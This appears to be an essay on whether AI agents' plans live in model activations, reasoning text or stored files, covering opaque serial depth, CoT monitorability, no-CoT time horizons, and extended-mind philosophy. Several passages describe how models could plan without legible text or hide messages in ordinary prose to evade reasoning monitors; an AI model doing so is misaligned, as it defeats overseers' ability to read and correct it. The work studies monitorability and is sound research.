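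Most of those thousands of steps are also routine arithmetic inside the layers rather than steps of thought. Training may leave much of a model's depth unused, or teach the model to use it better. Sheffield and colleagues mention work that trains a model to do, in a single forward pass, several reasoning steps it would otherwise write out. This leaves the depth unchanged, but the model does more of its reasoning where nobody can read it.

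A larger model isn't necessarily deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' calculator gave a depth of 4,096 for a 91-billion-parameter model that uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma.

### Designs that remove the limit

The limit depends on the model passing its long-running results through text. Several other designs let the model pass activations instead. The table shows how the opaque serial depth grows in each design, where $T_{\text{hidden}}$ is the number of reasoning steps the model takes without writing.

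| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent network, which passes a hidden state from each token to the next | $(L + T)\log D$ |
| Latent reasoning, which feeds the final activations back in as the next input | $L\,T_{\text{hidden}}(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Memory that stores activations between queries | No limit in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

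In a recurrent network, the depth grows in proportion to the length of the text, not its logarithm. With latent reasoning, it grows with every hidden step. If a system can read activations from a memory, modify them and write them back, the chain of computation can continue from one task to the next for as long as the system runs. Such an agent could develop a long plan without writing any of it down, or write a list that played no part in its planning.

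Sheffield and colleagues apply the idea to whole agents. For a model that reasons in text, they count a long run as no deeper than a single forward pass at the longest context. The same holds if the agent summarises its context, saves notes to a file or exchanges messages with other agents, as long as it does so in text. A date-parser agent that saves its four lines therefore adds nothing to its opaque depth. The encrypted item that Codex keeps after compaction would add depth only if it held activations rather than text.

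They also give a simple formula for their own version of the measure. A standard transformer with $L$ layers, $d$ numbers for each token and a context of $S$ tokens has a depth of roughly

$$L \cdot \left(4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17\right)$$

where the brackets $\lceil\ \rceil$ mean rounding up. An imaginary model with 64 layers, 4,096 numbers for each token and a context of 131,072 tokens would have a depth of 64 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 5,248. If it could take a thousand latent reasoning steps before writing anything, the depth would be over five million. These figures aren't directly comparable with those for Gemma above, because the two groups allow different basic operations.

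The deepest open-weight model with written reasoning that Sheffield and colleagues found has a depth of just under 17,000, and depth has grown slowly in recent years. Developers have mostly extended their models' reasoning by having them write more. Sheffield and colleagues accept that their measure has flaws. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high because of a few long chains of operations that take very little compute. The researchers don't think these chains make its reasoning harder to monitor.

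### Where OpenAI's claim about depth comes from

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a claim on X about the depth of the company's current models, including GPT-6 Astra, the flagship it released in September 2026. The Information had just reported that Astra uses recurrent depth, meaning the model passes its activations through the same block of layers several times before producing a token. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, describes safety researchers' alarm and the response from Pachocki and several colleagues, who said that OpenAI had limited the technique to keep the model's reasoning legible.

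Sheffield and colleagues quote Pachocki's statement that the depth of OpenAI's present frontier models is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If this is right, Astra can't have the million-step hidden chains that latent reasoning would allow. But it is the company's own claim about models whose designs are secret, and OpenAI has not released figures that would let outsiders check it. The claim is also consistent with a considerable increase in depth. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as those models. They estimate that even doubling the depth would take years through ordinary scaling.

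Looping doesn't remove written reasoning, although some coverage suggested it does. The machine-learning writer Raschka explains that reusing layers adds hidden computation before the next token, as ordinary layers do. A model with more of this computation may need fewer written steps, but he expects the same from a model that is simply larger. OpenAI has reported that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its earlier models' reasoning, though Sheffield and colleagues say the cause is unclear.

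### Tasks that need reasoning text

A model has to write something to do a task that is too long for one forward pass, but it might be able to disguise what it writes. Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this in 2025. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the models could perform well only by using written reasoning, and they struggled to perform well while also hiding what they were doing from a monitor that read the reasoning. This suggests that when a plan is too long to stay in the activations, a reader can usually find it in the text. However, a transformer could in principle learn to hide messages in ordinary-looking prose, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model to do so would eventually work.

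Models differ in which tasks they need text for. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* reports how Astra performs without writing out its reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT). A model's 50 per cent time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The researchers used 37 sets of problems from an earlier study, 31 of which required the model to give a short answer in a single forward pass.

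Astra's horizon is hard to estimate because it scored at least 98 per cent on ten of the sets, and the suite has too few long tasks that it fails. On the 31 short-answer sets, the usual calculation gives a horizon of two and a half hours, but the margin of error is too wide for the figure to mean much. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimate to 19 minutes, with a range from 8 minutes to an hour. The figure for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was 3 minutes.

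The upper end of that range depends heavily on the assumption. A commenter on the post objected that Astra might well solve about half of the tasks that take people two to four hours. The commenter would say only that Astra's horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The researchers agree that they need longer tasks. When they left out the sets that Astra had nearly mastered, they got a horizon of 9 minutes.

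The average combines very different results for different kinds of problem, and Astra's horizons are short on several puzzles that involve looking ahead. In the Tower of London, which psychologists use to test planning, the player moves coloured balls between pegs to match a target arrangement. The scores in the table were achieved without reasoning text.

| Problems | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Astra's 50% time horizon |
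|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of up to ten lookups | 63% | 100% | Too high to measure |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% | 1.2 minutes |
| Tower of London | 37% | 70% | 17 seconds |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% | 1.5 minutes |
| KenKen (a number puzzle) | 3% | 15% | 15 seconds |

Astra can evidently follow a chain of ten lookups, each depending on the last, in one forward pass. That is more steps than the date-parser list has. But on Tower of London puzzles, where the model has to find the steps itself, its time horizon is only seconds. These puzzles are more relevant for judging latent planning than the overall estimate of 19 minutes, which also reflects tests of scientific knowledge and arithmetic.

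The researchers also added a row of counting numbers (1, 2, 3 and so on) to some questions. With 500 of them, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose from 77 per cent to about 89 per cent. The model didn't choose the numbers, so they can't have carried its intermediate results. They let it compute more in parallel, with almost no change in its serial depth. Dots didn't help the older model that Lanham and colleagues tested. So when a recent model performs better after writing a list, that is even weaker evidence than it used to be that the model used the list's contents.

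These results make it plausible that Anthropic's newer models can do without a task list for familiar work, since recalling a routine and checking which steps are done shouldn't need much depth. But in a repair that lasts for hours, the right next step may depend on why three earlier attempts failed, and the agent may have needed thousands of tokens of reasoning to work that out. A single forward pass may not be able to repeat that reasoning, so the agent may need its conclusions in writing.

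## Whether the plan belongs to the model or to the whole system

Suppose an experiment shows that the four lines in the file guide the second date-parser run. The run changes the code and reruns the tests because of those lines, and would have done something else if the lines had been different. It is then following a plan that an earlier run, now ended, wrote. Between the runs, the scaffold kept the file on disk, although nothing in the scaffold's code can interpret "change the code".

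### Who might have the plan

The simplest answer is that the plan belongs to the model, since the same network wrote the lines and later read them. But a company may be running the same weights for thousands of users at once. If the weights had the plan, they would have it even while the network was translating a letter for someone else.

A single run, meaning the network working on one particular context, is a more natural owner of the plan. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest treating each session as a separate agent. The difficulty with this view is that nobody has the plan while the file sits on the disk between runs, and then a new owner picks it up, much as one builder might take over another's drawings.

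The scaffolded system (the model, the scaffold and the stored text together) exists throughout. It produced the plan in the first run, kept it, and carried it out in the second.

The plan might also belong to a person. SWE-agent's designers wrote the standard plan used in the experiments of Liu and colleagues, but writing a plan is different from adopting it in Bratman's sense. A developer whose code enforces the steps is a stronger candidate, because the steps will come in that order whichever model is running. A plan can also have more than one owner. A user who approves the four-line plan and leaves the agent to carry it out may share the plan, as a homeowner shares one with a builder.

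The forum post *Scaffolded Reproducers, Scaffolded Agents* suggests a stranger candidate for the plan's owner, the goal itself. Just as a virus needs a cell's machinery to reproduce, a "scaffolded agent" needs agentic machinery that isn't its own to achieve its goals. One of the post's examples is a goal in a person's mind, which shares the person's ability to plan with other goals. A plan file that several models carry out in succession would be similar. The post leaves open whether such a thing counts as an agent. A plan file can't choose between actions, though it may last longer than any model that reads it.

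### Otto's notebook

The best-known argument for counting stored text as part of a mind is a thought experiment. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he always carries. He hears about the exhibition, looks up the address in his notebook, and goes to 53rd Street.

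We would normally say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, say the same of Otto, because his notebook entry does for him what Inga's memory does for her. They rely on the principle that if something outside the head does a job we would readily call thinking if it happened inside the head, it is part of the person's thinking. Later writers call this the parity principle.

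Gertler separates the part of the argument about processing, such as calculations on a device that someone always carries, from the part about particular beliefs and desires. A plan in a memory file is closer to a belief or desire. If the second run could recall the four steps from its weights, we would say that the agent remembered its plan. By the parity principle, it shouldn't matter that the steps are on a disk instead.

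Clark and Chalmers point to four features of the notebook so that they don't have to count every library book as part of its reader's mind. The table shows how these features apply to a plan in a memory file.

| Otto and his notebook | An agent and its memory file |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Partly: Claude Code loads the index in every session, but the model has to open the detailed notes |
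| He can get at the information easily | Yes, once the text is in the context |
| He automatically accepts what he reads | Varies: some agents ignore relevant notes and others follow outdated ones |
| He wrote the entry because he accepted it at the time | Often, but a user or another model may have written it |

Clark and Chalmers doubt that the last feature is necessary, since people may acquire some beliefs without consciously accepting them. If it isn't necessary, a plan someone else wrote could still become the agent's own.

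The third feature is harder to establish. Accepting a plan presumably means adopting it, and Feng and colleagues found that agents often don't act on notes they can recall. If Otto looked up the address and then walked somewhere else a third of the time, we would be less inclined to say the notebook held his belief. So the argument works for an agent that reads and acts on its plan file, but not for every agent that has one.

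A critic could also say that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook, and came to believe that the museum was on 53rd Street when he read the entry. Clark and Chalmers reply that this adds a needless step, since nobody explains Inga's walk by saying that she believed the address was in her memory. The critic's description is more plausible for the date-parser agent, because its second run starts with a fresh context and may have no information that a plan exists until it opens the file.

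### Causes and parts

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of treating an object as part of a thought process merely because it is connected to one in the right way. The paper opens with a joke in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because "it was coupled to the mathematician". A mathematician may need a pencil to finish a proof, but in their view all the thinking still happens in her head.

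The same objection applies to the memory file. The file causes the second run to rerun the tests, but so does the electricity supply, and nobody counts the supply as part of the planner. The file is a more specific cause, since its content determines which action comes next. But a road sign's content also determines which way a driver turns, and the sign isn't part of the driver's mind.

Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* that a single neuron doesn't think either, however it is connected. He claims that the notebook is part of a larger system that has beliefs, which doesn't require the notebook itself to believe anything. This answers the joke, but it doesn't establish which connected objects belong to the system.

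In *Why the Mind Is Still in the Head*, Adams and Aizawa say their opponents also neglect what makes a process cognitive. Adams and Aizawa require, among other things, that it involve representations whose meaning doesn't derive from people's conventions. The words in Otto's notebook don't meet this requirement, since they have meaning only because English speakers use them that way.

Ruling out the four-line plan file because its meaning is derived doesn't support the view that the plan belongs to the model. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) suggests that any meaning in a language model's output derives from the people who wrote its training data. The same reasoning may therefore rule out the network that reads the file, in which case only people would have plans.

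Robert Rupert offers a less drastic alternative in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* (2004). On his view, thinking is often embedded, meaning it depends heavily on outside aids that are not part of it. For example, someone who wants to speak to a friend, the only other person in the room, can find them with a quick look for anything alive, without needing a detailed mental picture of the room. The room makes the task easier but doesn't become part of the person's mind.

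Rupert grants that we may need to study a person's surroundings to understand their thinking, but he denies that this makes the surroundings part of the thinking. Historians need to know about the German economy of the 1920s to fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland, yet that economy wasn't part of the invasion. He also argues that notebooks behave too differently from human memory for psychologists to group them together. For example, people who have memorised one set of paired names find it harder to learn new pairs that reuse some of the names, but old entries in a notebook don't make new ones harder to add. He thinks we should prefer the embedded view if it explains the evidence as well as the extended view does, because it requires fewer changes to existing psychology.

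This preference for the familiar unit is less helpful for language-model agents. Psychologists already study individual people, so the organism is the obvious unit for them, but researchers have no such tradition for agents. Some study the network alone, while others measure how well a model and a scaffold repair software together. Barandiaran and Almendros find it hard even to say what the system is with GPT. It could be the text as the network transforms it, the operations that transform it, or the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is processing. Rupert's other objection still applies, because a file that stores words exactly is quite unlike a network that stores knowledge across its weights.

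### A model with a library

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model can be like Otto. They put 58 of Clark's publications, nearly a million words, into a searchable database. When a user asks a question, a program called the Digital Andy App finds the most relevant passages and sends them to GPT-3.5 with the question. The researchers call the model with its retrieved passages "Digital Andy".

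The model may not need the passages. Without them, GPT-3.5 answered "Who is Otto?" with a remark about the Germanic origins of the name. But when the researchers told it to impersonate Clark, still without passages, it identified Otto correctly, presumably because its training data included text about him.

Smart and colleagues compare this to an Inga who remembers the museum's address but looks it up in her notebook anyway. They think her use of the notebook is still an extended process, just as someone who multiplies 777 by 999 on paper is using the paper even if they could do it in their head. But if she looked up the address, then ignored the entry and relied on her memory, the notebook would not be part of her belief. Similarly, the date-parser file can be the agent's plan even if the agent already knows the routine, but only if it uses the file.

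Information that the model can't have learned in training gives a clearer test. One question was about Clark's cat, Lolo. The model could answer it only when the App retrieved individual paragraphs, one of which mentioned the cat. When the App retrieved longer sections, its search failed to find one that mentioned her. For the agent, "the project's dates follow the British order" would be a better test item than "rerun the tests".

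Otto decides to consult his notebook, but GPT-3.5 doesn't decide to consult the database. The App searches it, writes the prompt, receives the answer and shows it to the user. Smart and colleagues therefore ask why the App should count as part of the model's extended memory, when the model could equally be part of the App. They conclude that Digital Andy isn't an extended system, but add in a footnote that this is the lead author's view and that the three of them disagree about how much the problem matters.

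They add that a model avoids this problem if it can request a search itself. In one such method, the model searches only when it predicts that its own answer will be poor. This also addresses the worry about redundancy, since the model doesn't look up information it already has. Coding agents likewise request information themselves whenever they open a file with a tool call.

In Claude Code, this standard treats two parts of the same notes differently. The index loads automatically, like the App's passages, while the model chooses to open the detailed notes, as Otto does. It would be odd for a plan to belong to the agent in one part but not the other if the agent followed it equally well in both cases. Smart and colleagues allow that Otto could have a helper who looks things up for him, as long as the helper acts at his request or anticipates his needs. Automatic loading might count as anticipating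 the agent's needs, although the developers arranged it. Whether the agent acts on the file's contents seems more important than who opens it.

### What remains between runs

Otto still has a mind without his notebook. He wants to see the exhibition, knows what a museum is and can ask someone the way. A model between runs has only its weights, which contain nothing about this user, this project or the goal of repairing anything. A new run gets the goal from text, either a new request or the file.

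Barandiaran and Almendros compare GPT to Leonard, the main character in the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories. He leaves himself notes, photographs and instructions, which restore some of his ability to act. But even Leonard remembers his life before his injury, and he wants revenge whether or not he has read his notes.

This difference weakens the comparison with Otto, because there is no continuing person to whom the file could belong. But it also gives the file a larger role than Otto's notebook has. Otto already knows where he wants to go and uses the notebook to find the address, while a plan file may also supply the goal. If anything has the date-parser plan overnight, the system that includes the file is a better candidate than the weights alone.

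Barandiaran and Almendros would object to calling either of them an agent. They set three conditions for autonomous agency, and their standard example of something that meets them is a bacterium swimming towards sugar:

- **Individuality:** the system produces or maintains itself, as the bacterium does by building its own membrane.
- **Normativity:** keeping itself going makes some things good or bad for it. Sugar is good for the bacterium, and poison is bad.
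- **Interactional asymmetry:** it is the source of its interaction with its surroundings. A patient whom a nurse moves is not the source of the movement, even if the movement is good for the patient.

On their account, a language model fails the first two because people build and maintain it, and its goals come from training and prompts. It fails the third only partly. A model normally just responds to its input, but tools, memory and written plans let it change the input it responds to next. They don't think these additions are enough to make it a genuine agent, but they acknowledge that someone who sees the mind as processing representations of the world could hardly deny that such systems are agents.

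These conditions have little to do with planning. The bacterium meets all three without planning anything, while MuZero plans its chess moves but has no body to maintain and did not choose to play. The argument does give good reason to doubt that the goal of repairing the parser is the agent's own in any deep sense. But the plan could still be the agent's, just as a contractor can have a plan for work that matters only to the client.

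### Planners made of parts that don't plan

Carlsmith leaves open the possibility that an agentic planner could consist of many interacting systems that aren't planners themselves. He is responding to the idea that developers might automate work with many narrow systems instead of one general planner. Together, those narrow systems could still make and execute plans.

In the Stanford robot, one program, STRIPS, made the plans and another, PLANEX, executed them. Carlsmith's definition requires both making and executing plans, so neither program qualifies alone, but the robot that ran them both can. Similarly, no single date-parser run both made the plan and finished carrying it out, but the scaffolded system did.

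The clause could matter even within one run, because a long series of forward passes that read and extend the same text might plan a whole repair even if no single pass can.

However, the clause only allows a planner to have parts that don't plan. It doesn't make every collection of parts a planner, since the collection still has to meet Carlsmith's "close enough" standard. A plan file that is never opened would not make a model and its scaffold meet that standard.

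It also doesn't tell us where the system ends. The user who requested the repair helped to produce the plan, and the test program helps to execute it. Trott discusses this worry, which philosophers call cognitive bloat, in *Language models vs. "LLM-equipped software tools"*. If everything that contributes to thinking is part of the thinker, the boundary might keep expanding forever. Trott suggests drawing the boundary separately for each behaviour and including only the components that matter for that behaviour. When an agent answers a question from the web, the system might include the model, its search calls and the pages it opened, but not the whole internet.

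On that approach, the system that reruns the tests includes the file if the agent acted because of the file. If the agent acted because it saw the failing test in the folder, the file isn't part of the system, even though it contains the words "rerun the tests". The system's boundary can therefore change from one action to the next, so the approach is better suited to explaining a single action than to deciding who has had a plan for a week.

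### What an edited plan can and can't show

Evidence that text drives action does not settle whether the plan belongs to the scaffolded system. Reversing the steps in a file could reverse what the agent does even if the file were not part of the planner. Clark and Chalmers describe the same experiment with Otto, imagining a twin who is exactly like him except that he has mistakenly written 51st Street in his notebook, so he goes to 51st Street.

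Clark and Chalmers say that the twins have different beliefs because they have different notebooks. Rupert could say that they have the same mind and use different notebooks. Both accounts predict that each twin will go to the street written in his notebook. The experiment shows that Otto uses the notebook, which nobody in the debate denies.

The argument needs a further premise to get from the claim that the model uses a plan to a conclusion about whose plan it is. One possibility is the parity principle, on which anything that plays the same role as a remembered plan is part of the planner. Adams and Aizawa reject that principle and require the right kind of process and the right kind of meaning. Editing the file can't settle which premise is correct, because the two sides disagree about how to describe the result.

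A negative result is more decisive than a positive one. If no edit to the file changes what the agent does, the file isn't guiding the agent, and both sides should agree that it isn't the agent's plan in that case. A positive result doesn't establish by itself that the file is part of the planner.

Changing the network's activations can change the agent's action, and the agent can't act without the network, but neither fact proves that the plan belongs to the network alone. A part can be necessary for planning without containing the plan, as the heart is in a person.

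### Two models and two sets of notes

Experiments can answer the narrower question of whether the content that determines the agent's actions stays with the file or with the model. The simplest test is to run each of two models with each of two sets of notes.

Suppose a project has one bug in its date parser and another in its calendar export, and an agent can fix them in either order. Without notes, model A usually starts with the parser and model B with the export. Two sets of notes are identical except that notes 1 list the parser first and notes 2 list the export first. Every run starts from the same files and request.

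Let $p_{A1}$ be the percentage of runs in which model A, given notes 1, repairs the parser first, and define the other three percentages in the same way. The average effect of changing the notes is

$$N = \frac{(p_{A1} - p_{A2}) + (p_{B1} - p_{B2})}{2}$$

and the average effect of changing the model is

$$M = \frac{(p_{A1} - p_{B1}) + (p_{A2} - p_{B2})}{2}$$

All the figures in this table are invented.

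| Possible result | A, notes 1 | A, notes 2 | B, notes 1 | B, notes 2 | $N$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The notes decide | 95 | 5 | 95 | 5 | 90 | 0 |
| The model decides | 90 | 90 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Both matter | 90 | 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| Only model A uses the notes | 95 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 45 | 40 |

If the notes determine the order of the steps, a new model that takes over the same file will follow the same order. Someone who favours the extended view could say that the system has kept its plan and replaced a part, while someone who favours Rupert's view could say that two models have used the same document, as two cooks might use one recipe. Neither could say that the order was stored only in the first model.

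If the order comes from the model alone, either from its habits or from planning it does without consulting the file, then deleting the notes would not change the order.

When the file and the model both affect the order, neither fully determines it. An agent might follow the notes in some runs and its usual habit in others, or it might weigh the two every time. The percentages can't show which of these happens, but the reasoning in individual runs might.

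The last two results have nearly the same averages, so researchers should look at each model separately. In the last result, the notes are a plan for a system that contains model A but unused text for a system that contains model B.

The design needs one more step to test whether it matters who wrote the notes. Each model could write one version with the parser first and another with the export first. If model A followed its own notes more often than model B's notes with the same steps, the wording might be helping it. Researchers could then paraphrase both sets to see whether the advantage came from the wording or from details model A had included.

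### Models reading each other's notes

In practice, some coding tools let one model write a plan and a cheaper one carry it out. Liu and colleagues came close to the crossed design when they gave four models the same altered plans, although people had written those plans. The models followed them to different degrees.

In *Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?*, Fu, Qi and colleagues (2026) had three models each organise the same long conversations into linked documents. They then froze each set of documents and had four models use it to answer 1,540 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

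| Memory written by | Read by GPT-5.6 Luna | Read by Gemini 3 Flash | Read by DeepSeek V4 Flash | Read by Qwen 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 92.34 | 92.79 | 93.18 | 93.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.95 | 91.17 | 93.12 | 91.23 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 92.01 | 92.86 | 92.73 | 90.13 |

Every combination scored between 90 and 94 per cent, so the models evidently did not need to have written a memory to use it. Gemini and DeepSeek did slightly worse with their own memories than with the other two models' memories, and GPT-5.6 Luna did only slightly better with its own. These differences are too small to conclude much from, but they show no sign of a private code that only the writer understands.

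The result doesn't show that a model would carry out another model's plan, because the agents in this experiment only had to find facts to answer questions. All three memories also included the original conversations, so a reader could check those when a summary was unclear. In a separate test with GPT-6 Luna as both writer and reader, removing access to the originals lowered accuracy from 88.96 to 80.32 per cent.

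The memories were also meant to agree, since they described the same conversations. When two sets of notes support the same answer, we can't tell from a correct answer which set the model relied on, or whether it relied on either. The two-by-two design therefore gives the notes different orders. A version of Fu and colleagues' experiment that used plans could give each reader several equally good plans from different writers and record which steps it followed.

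### Replacing the model or the file

If the plan belongs to the scaffolded system, testing the model alone isn't enough. Trott makes a similar point about ability. If a model does arithmetic well only with a calculator, it is misleading to say the model is good at arithmetic, and someone who uses it without the calculator will get worse results. With plans, people can make the opposite mistake of judging the system by the model alone. A developer who tests a new model with an empty memory will learn what it plans from scratch, but not what it will do with a file that an earlier model has been updating for months.

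The tests should therefore include the files and scaffold that the agent will use, and span more than one run. When developers replace a model, they could give the new one the old files and check which unfinished steps it takes up. They could also plant a step in those files that the new model would be unlikely to think of on its own.

Whether replacing the model removes a plan depends on where the plan was stored. A plan that existed only in reasoning text may be lost, since some models can't read other models' reasoning, but the next model could still read a plan saved in an ordinary text file. If the scaffold enforces the plan, replacing the model would not change the order of the steps.

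Deleting the plan file may not remove the plan. The steps may still be in the context of a run that has already read them, or the model may know the routine from training. It may also work out the same steps again from the request and the state of the project. To test whether deletion removed anything, researchers would have to start a new run without the file and compare its steps with those of a run that had it. If a step is missing from the new run, such as repairing the parser before the export, that step probably depended on the file.
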